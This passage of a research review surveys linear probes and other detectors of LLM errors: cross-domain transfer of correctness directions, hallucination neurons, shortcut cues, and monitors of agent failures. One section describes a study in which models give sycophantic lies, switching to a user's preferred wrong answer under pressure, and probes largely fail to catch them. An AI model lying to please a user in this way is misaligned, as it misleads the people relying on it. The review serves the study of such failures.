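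Early signals may also be weak because of how the steps are labelled. A failed run may begin with several good steps, and labelling them all as failing gives a probe misleading examples. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by finding the first serious error that the agent never corrects and treating the steps before it as valid. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses linear probes to locate the failing step in a finished transcript. Each probe scores every step from the activations at that step's last token and picks the highest-scoring step.

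Recognising hard tasks can help decide where to use computing time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. The agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated chance of success and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. The estimates came partly from another model's results, and the two models' success rates on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. A trivia detector that transferred only by recognising hard tasks might therefore help choose which tasks to attempt.

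Deciding when to stop a run requires much more accuracy. Adding an early-stopping monitor to this way of choosing tasks did not increase the number solved. In simulations on one of the collections, stopping runs after five turns helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors that the researchers tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

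## Whether domains share a correctness direction

Probes trained on trivia usually lose much of their accuracy on mathematics, and researchers have barely tested them on code or tool calls. One explanation for the losses is that a model has a separate correctness direction for each task, so trivia answers contain no information about the direction for mathematics. Another is that a model has both general and task-specific directions, and a probe trained on one task learns a mixture of them.

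If the correctness directions are separate, every new task needs its own labelled errors. If a general direction exists, training a detector on enough different tasks might isolate it, and the detector could then work on tasks that nobody has labelled.

### Low similarity between probes

The main evidence for separate directions comes from Azizian and colleagues, who compared the weights of their probes trained on seven datasets. On Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and probes transferred well between these two datasets. This fits the 0.59 correlation between similarity and transfer mentioned earlier.

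They also trained sparse probes, using the penalty λ·Σ|θⱼ| instead of the usual penalty on large weights. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so the remaining weights show which of the 3,584 entries in the activation vector a probe uses. The sparse probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of datasets, the probes had less than 15% of their entries in common, but those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had more than 30% in common.

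Low overlap between two sparse probes does not by itself show that they detect different things, because a sparse probe may keep either of two entries that carry nearly the same information. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two probes trained on separate halves of TriviaQA. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies questions that lack necessary information, uses this kind of baseline for the angles between its directions.

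Two probes with a low cosine can still have something in common. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 (1/√3584), so a cosine of 0.2 is small but well above chance.

Correctness directions from two domains can also look separate because they were estimated badly. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions with prewritten answers from ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology and TruthfulQA. For each domain, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between right and wrong answers. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. The researchers conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces.

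Their biology result suggests the opposite. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction had a cosine below 0.16 with the biology direction, yet choosing answers with the ARC direction raised biology accuracy by 20 points over choosing the most probable answer. The biology direction gave no improvement, perhaps because it was fitted on only 10 to 30 examples per subject. The low cosine may therefore reflect a noisy estimate of the biology direction.

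The TruthfulQA results fit their conclusion better. On the three smallest models, the ARC direction raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for TruthfulQA's own direction. Lee and colleagues also found little alignment between TruthfulQA's direction and those of two dialogue datasets, with cosines of about 0.12.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Single neurons give a similar picture. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, could predict errors on TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether these "hallucination neurons" work in other domains. They measured each neuron's contribution as

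contribution = a · |w|

where a is the neuron's activation and w is the vector through which it affects the rest of the model. A sparse logistic regression then selected the neurons that best predicted errors.

The experiments covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets, which were TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, and one each on legal rulings, financial news sentiment, moral judgements, and security flaws in code. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

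| Trained on | Trivia | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

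The average score was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and every model showed a clear gap. The code column can't be used to judge transfer, because even a detector trained on code scored only 0.585. The code task also involved judging existing code rather than writing programs. Without code, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so the gap does not depend on code.

The best transfer was between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice, and the shared format could explain the result equally well. Some transfers were far below chance, such as a detector on Nemotron-4B that was trained on code and scored 0.21 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as neurons playing opposite roles in the two domains. But both tasks ask for one of two verdicts, so a detector that had only learned which verdict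 was usually wrong in one dataset could rank answers backwards in the other. Some tests were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

The choice of neurons is not very stable even within a domain. When the researchers retrained a classifier with different random seeds, the average overlap between the sets of chosen neurons was 0.47, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap would have about 64 in common. Retraining alone would therefore produce some of the difference in neurons between domains, but it can't explain the drop in AUROC.

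Silencing the neurons changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so they seem to accompany errors rather than cause them. Each detector was trained on a single domain, so the experiment can't show whether training on several domains would have found neurons that work in all of them.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe's failure to transfer to other domains is poor evidence against a general direction. A probe trained on one domain uses whatever separates true from false there, which may combine general and domain-specific directions. If the domain-specific part is strong, the probe can fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

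They built sets of true and false statements of five types:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements and their false versions, about 1,200 for each type except ethical, which had 4,000 items adapted from an existing dataset. The researchers presented each statement as if the tested model had written it, then averaged the model's activations over the statement's tokens. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B.

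Logistic-regression probes scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical ones. Transfer was much better than between trivia and mathematics in earlier tests, even though logical truths also require a kind of reasoning.

The probes failed on two sets of lies. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without pressure and then with a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. They paired it with a case in which the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. Probes trained on the five types of statement scored about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. The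 result was similar when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every lie was also an error.

The other set used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The researchers counted true statements as lies because telling the truth violates what the user expects. The probes again scored about 0.55. A probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, partly because its training labels reversed literal truth. This test is therefore less relevant to error detection than the one on sycophancy.

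A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe, including on both sets of lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain often fails to find them.

The separation also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the statement types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, the probes scored 0.62 on the 70B model and 0.59 on the 8B model.

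### Removing directions one at a time

To isolate general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues used a procedure called Stratified INLP:

1. They train a probe on all the domains together and take its direction v, scaled to length 1.
2. They remove that direction from every activation vector h by computing h_new = h − (h·v)v.
3. They train another probe on what remains and repeat, which gives a series of general directions at right angles to each other.
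4. They remove these directions, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, and then train probes on one domain at a time.

If h = (3, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 5.8, and subtracting 5.8v from h gives h_new = (−0.48, 0.36). The new vector has no component along v, so a later probe has to use a different direction.

The first general direction correctly classified between 85% and 100% of examples, depending on the domain. The directions found in step 4 were accurate on their own domains but close to chance on most others. A single-domain probe can therefore include a strong signal that doesn't help on most other domains. It isn't clear that this signal always concerns truth, since language models wrote most of the false statements, and any remaining difference in wording between true and false statements would produce the same results.

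Another experiment suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not all. The researchers erased all the information that a linear probe could use to classify one type of statement, then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own types and transferred to some of the others.

The general direction was less useful than the specific ones for shifting the model toward right answers. On 1,024 factual questions, adjusting Llama-8B's activations along specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of their probabilities by about 5%. Adjusting them along the general direction lowered the relative log-probability by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. If so, training on all domains would have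 combined several separate signals without finding a common one.

### A cosine that accounts for the data

The ordinary cosine treats every direction in activation space equally. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a probe's weights matter little where the activations barely change. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by the variation along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together, then

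weighted cosine = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Take two probes with weights w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is

(100·1·1 + 1·3·(−3)) / (100·1² + 1·3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

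The activation (10, 1) scores 13 on one probe and 7 on the other, while (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13. The first entry dominates both scores, so the probes rank most examples similarly. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They attribute the modest correlation found by Azizian and colleagues, equivalent to an R² of 0.35, to the limits of the ordinary cosine. Azizian and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

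The ordinary cosine is the same both ways, so it also can't explain why transfer between two domains is often better in one direction than in the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives an example with probes that predict the result of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) scored 0.93 on TriviaQA, but a TriviaQA probe scored only 0.59 on language inference. The weighted cosine can differ with the direction of transfer because it uses the test domain's covariance.

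An R² of 0.98 is less informative than it sounds, however. The calculation needs a reference probe trained on labelled data from the test domain, and anyone with those labels could measure the transfer directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, also proved that the two quantities are closely related by construction. Let s be the gap between the average scores that a transferred probe gives to right and wrong answers, divided by the spread within each group. With balanced classes and bell-shaped scores,

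AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

The second formula assumes that the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly. Under this assumption, the weighted cosine is also the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels. At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45. At s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. The weighted cosine is therefore close to a second measurement of transfer and can't explain why transfer succeeds or fails.

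Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found a straight-line relationship with an R² of at least 0.93 in eight combinations of model, layer and subject, including gender classification. The R² fell to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes, and to 0.67 in simulations where the classes were poorly separated. In their real data, the best possible separation s was above 20 for every dataset, measured on the examples used to fit the probes. SAPLMA's in-domain AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K corresponds to an s of only 1.35, so the relationship may not hold for mathematics or code.

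In any case, a better measure of similarity would not change how poorly Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred.

### What joint training can show

A probe trained on all domains can succeed even if the domains share no correctness direction. For example, Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the seven task-specific probes. Adding the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. Their joint probe, like the one in the Truthfulness Spectrum paper, was trained on answers from every test task, so the two papers agree on the comparison they both made.

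A made-up example shows which tests can separate the explanations. Suppose right and wrong answers in every task differ by 3 along an entry used only by that task. In one version, they also differ by 1 along an entry common to all tasks. Every entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each probe is a difference of means. The AUROCs on a target task would be:

| Training data | With a common entry | Without one |
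|---|---|---|
| The target task | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One other task | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Six other tasks | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Forty other tasks | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| The target and six other tasks | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Training on all seven tasks works well in both versions, so its success is not evidence of a common direction. The rows that leave out the target task are the informative ones, and they also show why six other tasks may be too few. Even in the first version, where the common entry exists, a probe trained on the other six tasks does far worse than one trained on the target. Azizian and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out one dataset at a time, so their result does not rule out a weak common direction. It does suggest that such a direction would be much less useful than labels from the target task.

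*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer to datasets left out of training. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on science questions, commonsense questions and fact checking. Training on several datasets other than the target raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 on five instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped on three older GPT-2 models. This is good evidence for a common direction, at least among these datasets. The practical gain is smaller, because Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer is true already scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the same three tasks.

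### Statements given to a model and its own mistakes

Cho and colleagues used prewritten answers, and Ying and colleagues used prewritten statements for their five types of truth. Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models generated. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can detect a conflict when given the statement that Berlin is the capital. If the same model has learned a wrong birth year and gives it as an answer, there may be no conflict to detect. A direction that represents conflict with what the model has learned could therefore work on statements from many domains and still miss many of the model's own errors.

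In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B and 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues compared prepared answers with answers the model wrote itself. A probe trained and tested on prepared answers scored 0.943. The difference-of-means direction from the prepared answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, and its cosine similarity with the direction from those answers was −0.095. The questions came from the same dataset, so changing the source of the answers was enough to make transfer fail.

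The form of the answer may have contributed. Armstrong and colleagues used their ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had generated to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect selector. They attribute this result to the longer, more conversational wording of the generated answers. Testing the direction on prewritten answers worded in the same style would show whether they are right.

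The prompt can also affect how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task scored 0.96 on factual tasks, while a probe trained on another transferred poorly. When the prompt told the model to assess truth, the second probe also reached 0.96. Harder tasks remained a problem even with such instructions, because the activations for true and false cases overlapped too much.

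Some transfer does occur on models' own answers. The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, transferred to cities and simple arithmetic. Results may also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred correctness probes among three datasets and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. On Llama, the probes kept 81% of this advantage after transfer. On Gemma they kept none on average, although they had worked on the data they were trained on.

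### An experiment for mathematics, code and tool use

The evidence supports a partly general correctness direction for statements and prewritten answers about facts. It is still unclear whether such a direction exists for models' own work in mathematics, code and tool use. Settling this would require one experiment covering factual questions, mathematics, code and tool calls. It should use several datasets for each type of task and take every answer from the same model.

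Researchers could mark mathematics by its final answers and code by running tests. For tool calls, they could run each call in a test environment and compare the result with the intended one, so that a harmless difference in wording doesn't count as an error. They would then leave out one whole family, train on the other three, and test on the family left out. The two explanations make different predictions:

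| Test on the family left out | Separate directions | General and specific directions |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the other three families | AUROC stays near 0.5, however many datasets they include | AUROC is above 0.5 and rises as training becomes more varied |
| Remove the directions learned from the other families, then train a probe on this one | Almost no loss | A clear loss |

The second test needs a control that removes the same number of random directions, since removing any part of the activations might do some harm. The researchers would also have to compare attempts at the same problem, because a general signal could come from recognising hard problems rather than detecting mistakes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* offers several other safeguards, including choosing the layer from the training data alone, removing the part of the activations that word counts can predict, and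 deciding in advance how each result will be interpreted.

Leaving out a whole family of tasks from training is especially important when testing transfer to tool use. *GRADE* (2026) predicts agent failures from graphs of how an agent's steps depend on each other. Training on one collection of agent runs and testing on another gave results at or below chance for most pairs, so the paper pools five collections and tests on a sixth. For five of the six targets, the training pool includes another collection from the same broad family, such as coding, so success could come from what the two collections have in common. Only the test on web tasks leaves out a whole family.

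## What detectors have learned: knowledge, difficulty or surface cues

A direction can work in several domains without measuring correctness. Suppose a question-only probe scores 0.80 on trivia. It may detect whether this particular model has stored the fact or whether the question is hard for any model, or it may rely on a surface cue such as the question's format. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so a probe can gain accuracy by recognising that format.

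Where a probe transfers should depend on what it detects. A probe that detects stored knowledge should work on other factual questions but help little when the model has to calculate the answer. A probe that detects difficulty should work on tasks that are hard for similar reasons, and a probe trained on another model's activations should do about as well. A probe that relies on a surface cue should transfer only where the cue accompanies errors in the same way, and a classifier given only the text should match its performance.

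### Topic and question type

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone predicts errors. They passed each question through a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too few to hold much factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, although it had no access to Llama.

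The sources of this signal include topic, question format and incomplete reference answers. Topic matters because a model may know more about science than history. As an example of an incomplete reference answer, one dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

To control for topic, the researchers regrouped ParaRel, a set of factual questions, so that no topic appeared in both training and testing. The table compares the text classifier with a neural probe on Llama's activations and a score based on token probability. To compute that score, they asked Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token.

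| Detector | Original split | No shared topics |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe does far better than token probability on the original split but slightly worse on new topics. It still beats the text classifier by 0.13 there, so it had learned more than the topic. This gap is only a rough measure of what comes from the model itself, because Llama's activations may also capture features of the question that the classifier's small encoder misses. The text baseline in *No Answer Needed* similarly does well on TriviaQA but transfers poorly.

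### The shortcut in RAGTruth

A cue that separates whole tasks can be even more misleading. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a corpus of model answers based on supplied material, with the hallucinated words labeled. It covers question answering, summaries and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured records into prose.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-examined several detectors on this corpus. One was ReDeEP, a leading method that estimates how much a model draws on the supplied text and how much on what it learned in training. With Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP scored 0.73 on the whole corpus, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text writing.

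The overall score can exceed all three because it also compares answers from different tasks. Most data-to-text answers contain hallucinations, and their prompts use JSON, a format for structured data. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the task. The published figures fit a test set with 150 answers per task, of which 123 data-to-text answers, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries contain hallucinations. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else would have an AUROC of

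½ + ½ · (123/226 − 27/224) = 0.71

This matches the figure Dubanowska and colleagues report for the rule. SAPLMA scored 0.70 and the two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75. A linear probe could identify the JSON prompts perfectly from Llama's activations, so the cue was available to any detector trained on those activations. The low scores within tasks make the cue the most likely explanation, but this doesn't prove that every detector used it.

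After training or tuning on RAGTruth, five detectors did poorly on SQuAD, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55. A logistic-regression probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 when trained and tested on the same RAGTruth task, but 0.45 to 0.56 when trained on one task and tested on another. Each task therefore had some signal that did not transfer to the others.

### Length affects the marking too

Answer length can bias both the detector's score and the labels used to test it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied this with eight uncertainty scores, four models, four datasets and seven ways of marking answers.

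Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". Word-overlap scoring gives the reply a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. This is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the correct reply is marked wrong. A detector that uses the probability of the whole answer also tends to rate longer replies as riskier, because it multiplies more probabilities together. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.95 and a six-token answer has 0.74. This shared bias against longer replies raises the detector's AUROC.

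Santilli and colleagues prove that random marking errors don't systematically favour any detector, but errors related to a detector's score do. In their experiments, scores based only on answer length were competitive under word-overlap marking but came last when language models marked the answers. The language models' marks also agreed best with human marks on 450 of the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues report that some established detectors lost up to 45.9% of their performance when marking followed human judgement more closely.

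A detector that has learned to use length as a cue may do worse than chance on a new task, because the link between length and error may reverse. Longer trivia answers may be wrong more often, while successful agent runs may be longer than failed ones, as the customer-service results on τ²-bench suggested.

### Predictors shared between models

Text-only controls can't show whether a probe detects its own model's knowledge or how hard a task is for models in general. Testing this requires a second model.

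Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each model would answer correctly. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These similar scores are weak evidence that the two models had the same information, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

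When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. The predictor is then in effect answering the questions itself, so its success doesn't depend on access to the first model's uncertainty.

The researchers also trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on answers from eight models. This shared predictor's AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained separately for each model. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had not been trained on, it scored 0.876, while a predictor trained on Phi's own answers scored 0.853. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, the shared predictor scored 0.89 on Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the separate one 0.84.

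The shared predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROC of 0.896 versus 0.895), but its probabilities were less accurate (calibration error of 0.105 versus 0.023). Rescaling them with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the calibration error to 0.031.

### How agreement hides a model's own knowledge

These results suggest that a model has little special information about its own correctness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that ordinary tests can hide such information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested this in five steps:

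1. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer three factual datasets (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set similar to GSM8K).
2. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question.
3. For each target model, they trained one linear probe on its own activations and others on the activations of the other models. Every probe predicted whether the target model would be right.
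4. They compared the probes on the full test sets, averaging AUROC over layers.
5. They repeated the comparison, without retraining, on only those questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave a clear advantage only for Gemma on factual questions. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage may come from representing the questions better.

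The models had the same outcome, both right or both wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. This agreement helps an outside probe. For example, suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly and have the same outcome on 80% of them. A detector that used only whether the second model was right would predict whether the first was right with an AUROC of 0.80. It would be wrong on every question where their outcomes differed.

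On those questions, each model's own activations did better than the others' in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, but this is not 5 AUROC points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

When the test also included the larger Qwen-3-32B as a source, the three original models gained only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on facts from using their own activations instead of the best alternative. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of the distance between the best alternative's AUROC and a perfect 1.0, which implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the best alternative and 0.53 for Gemma's own activations. Even a model's own activations were therefore barely useful on these questions when averaged over layers. Choosing the best layer raised Gemma's gain to 0.081.

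On MATH, the models' own activations did slightly worse than the alternatives, by 0.004 to 0.011. On factual questions, their advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, but no layer gave a consistent advantage in mathematics.

This test probably exaggerates the practical value of a model's own activations. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma can answer a question correctly, they give the wrong prediction for Llama whenever Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage on the questions in this test. That disadvantage can only arise if the activations contain some information specific to Gemma, so the finding that such information exists holds up. But on ordinary questions, the gain from using a model's own activations is close to zero.

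### Why a trivia probe might fail on mathematics

Even if trivia probes detect whether the model has retrieved a fact, the lack of such a fact in mathematics problems can explain only a small part of the probes' failure on them. Question-only trivia probes fell almost to chance on GSM8K, a far larger loss than the few hundredths that the model-specific signal had added.

Another experiment by Ashuach and colleagues suggests a larger cause. They replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the model's activations for that sentence. The new probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA, 54% on Mintaka and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, the new probes scored about 0.49, no better than guessing.

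Much of what detectors learn from trivia may therefore be the model's familiarity with the people, places and things in a question. Familiarity with "savings account" does little to predict whether a model can solve a school word problem like those in GSM8K. In MATH, a word such as "eigenvalue" reveals the topic, and some topics are harder than others. If rare terms are also unfamiliar to the model, a probe trained on trivia that reads only the question should do better on MATH than on GSM8K.

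Several other explanations are possible:

- **Timing.** The probes read activations before the model had written any working, and a model's own activations might become more informative during the solution. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because trivia probes that read finished answers also transferred poorly.
- **Too few problems.** Each pair of models had different outcomes on only 142 to 216 GSM1K problems. On MATH the number was between 2,519 and 2,967, so the lack of an advantage there is hard to blame on sample size.
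- **Harder questions.** Questions that divide the models may be unusually hard, which could affect the probes in other ways. Ashuach and colleagues reply that this should hurt all the probes equally. That need not be true, but a general effect of difficulty would also have to explain why only the factual questions favoured a model's own activations.

Results on simple arithmetic count against the claim that trivia probes detect only stored facts. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia also worked on single operations such as 531 times 955, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. It may have worked because large numbers are both less familiar and harder to multiply. Comparing easy and hard operations on equally common numbers would test this explanation.

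### Confidently held false beliefs

Stored knowledge is also an imperfect guide to truth on factual questions. For example, a model may link Barack Obama strongly with Chicago and use that link both to say correctly that he studied there and to say wrongly that he was born there.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from ordinary guesses. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the person; otherwise, they called it unassociated.

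The table gives AUROCs for separating each type of error from correct answers on Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal that worked well on guesses did much worse on associated errors. This is partly because the sorting rule picks out errors that depend on the person's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. The rule can't explain the whole drop, since it did not use token probability or agreement between samples.

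Associated errors were also more common for well-known people. They made up 1% of all answers about the least popular group and 14% of all answers about the most popular group, or about 1% and 29% of errors. A detector tested on obscure people could therefore look much better than it would on the people users ask about most, even though the questions are factual in both cases.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After Llama was trained to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading associations directly and likewise found confident, consistent errors that probes, confidence scores and comparisons between samples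 missed.

### What activations add in long reasoning

In mathematics, the written solution offers many surface cues, including its length and how often the model backtracks. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard for showing that activations add something before they evaluated their probes. A probe's AUROC had to exceed that of the best baseline without activations by at least 0.05, and the 95% interval for the difference had to exclude zero.

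The researchers collected four or more solutions to each of 35,854 hard problems from 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. They then restarted the wrong solutions from various points, usually eight or sixteen times per point, and recorded how often the model reached the right answer. If p_t is the success rate from point t, the best rate still available is

V*_t = the highest p at point t or any later point

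Suppose the success rates at five successive points are 0.50, 0.25, 0.63, 0 and 0. The values of V* are then 0.63, 0.63, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the model went wrong just before the fourth point. The researchers treated a solution as lost once V* was 0.1 or less. If V* was that low from the start, they classed the problem as beyond the model. If V* never fell that low, they classed the solution as a near miss.

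| Task | Model | Probe | Best baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the final answer is right | 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | Below the margin |
| Predict whether the final answer is right | 8B | 0.81 | 0.77 | Below the margin |
| Separate problems beyond the model from solutions lost partway | 4B | – | – | Gain of 0.049, below the margin |
| Separate problems beyond the model from solutions lost partway | 8B | – | – | Gain of 0.055, meets the margin |
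| Find the step where the solution was lost | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% | No gain |
| Find the step where the solution was lost | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% | No gain |

For the first task, the baseline used eleven features of the written solution. The probe's advantage over it was statistically clear but only about 0.04, which fell short of the margin. Most of the 0.81 could therefore come from cues visible in the text. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the prediction, which suggests that the activations held some further information.

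The contrast between the two models on the second task is less meaningful than it looks, because 0.049 and 0.055 are almost the same and their intervals all include 0.05. The classifier for that task also used an expanded version of the activations, which did better than ordinary activations.

For the last task, the percentages are the share of predictions within two steps of the correct step. The baseline guessed a step at a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. With the 4B model, the probe did not beat this baseline in any of ten runs, but averaging five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. The labels came from a small number of restarts, and some activations came from an earlier step than intended, so a better probe might still succeed.

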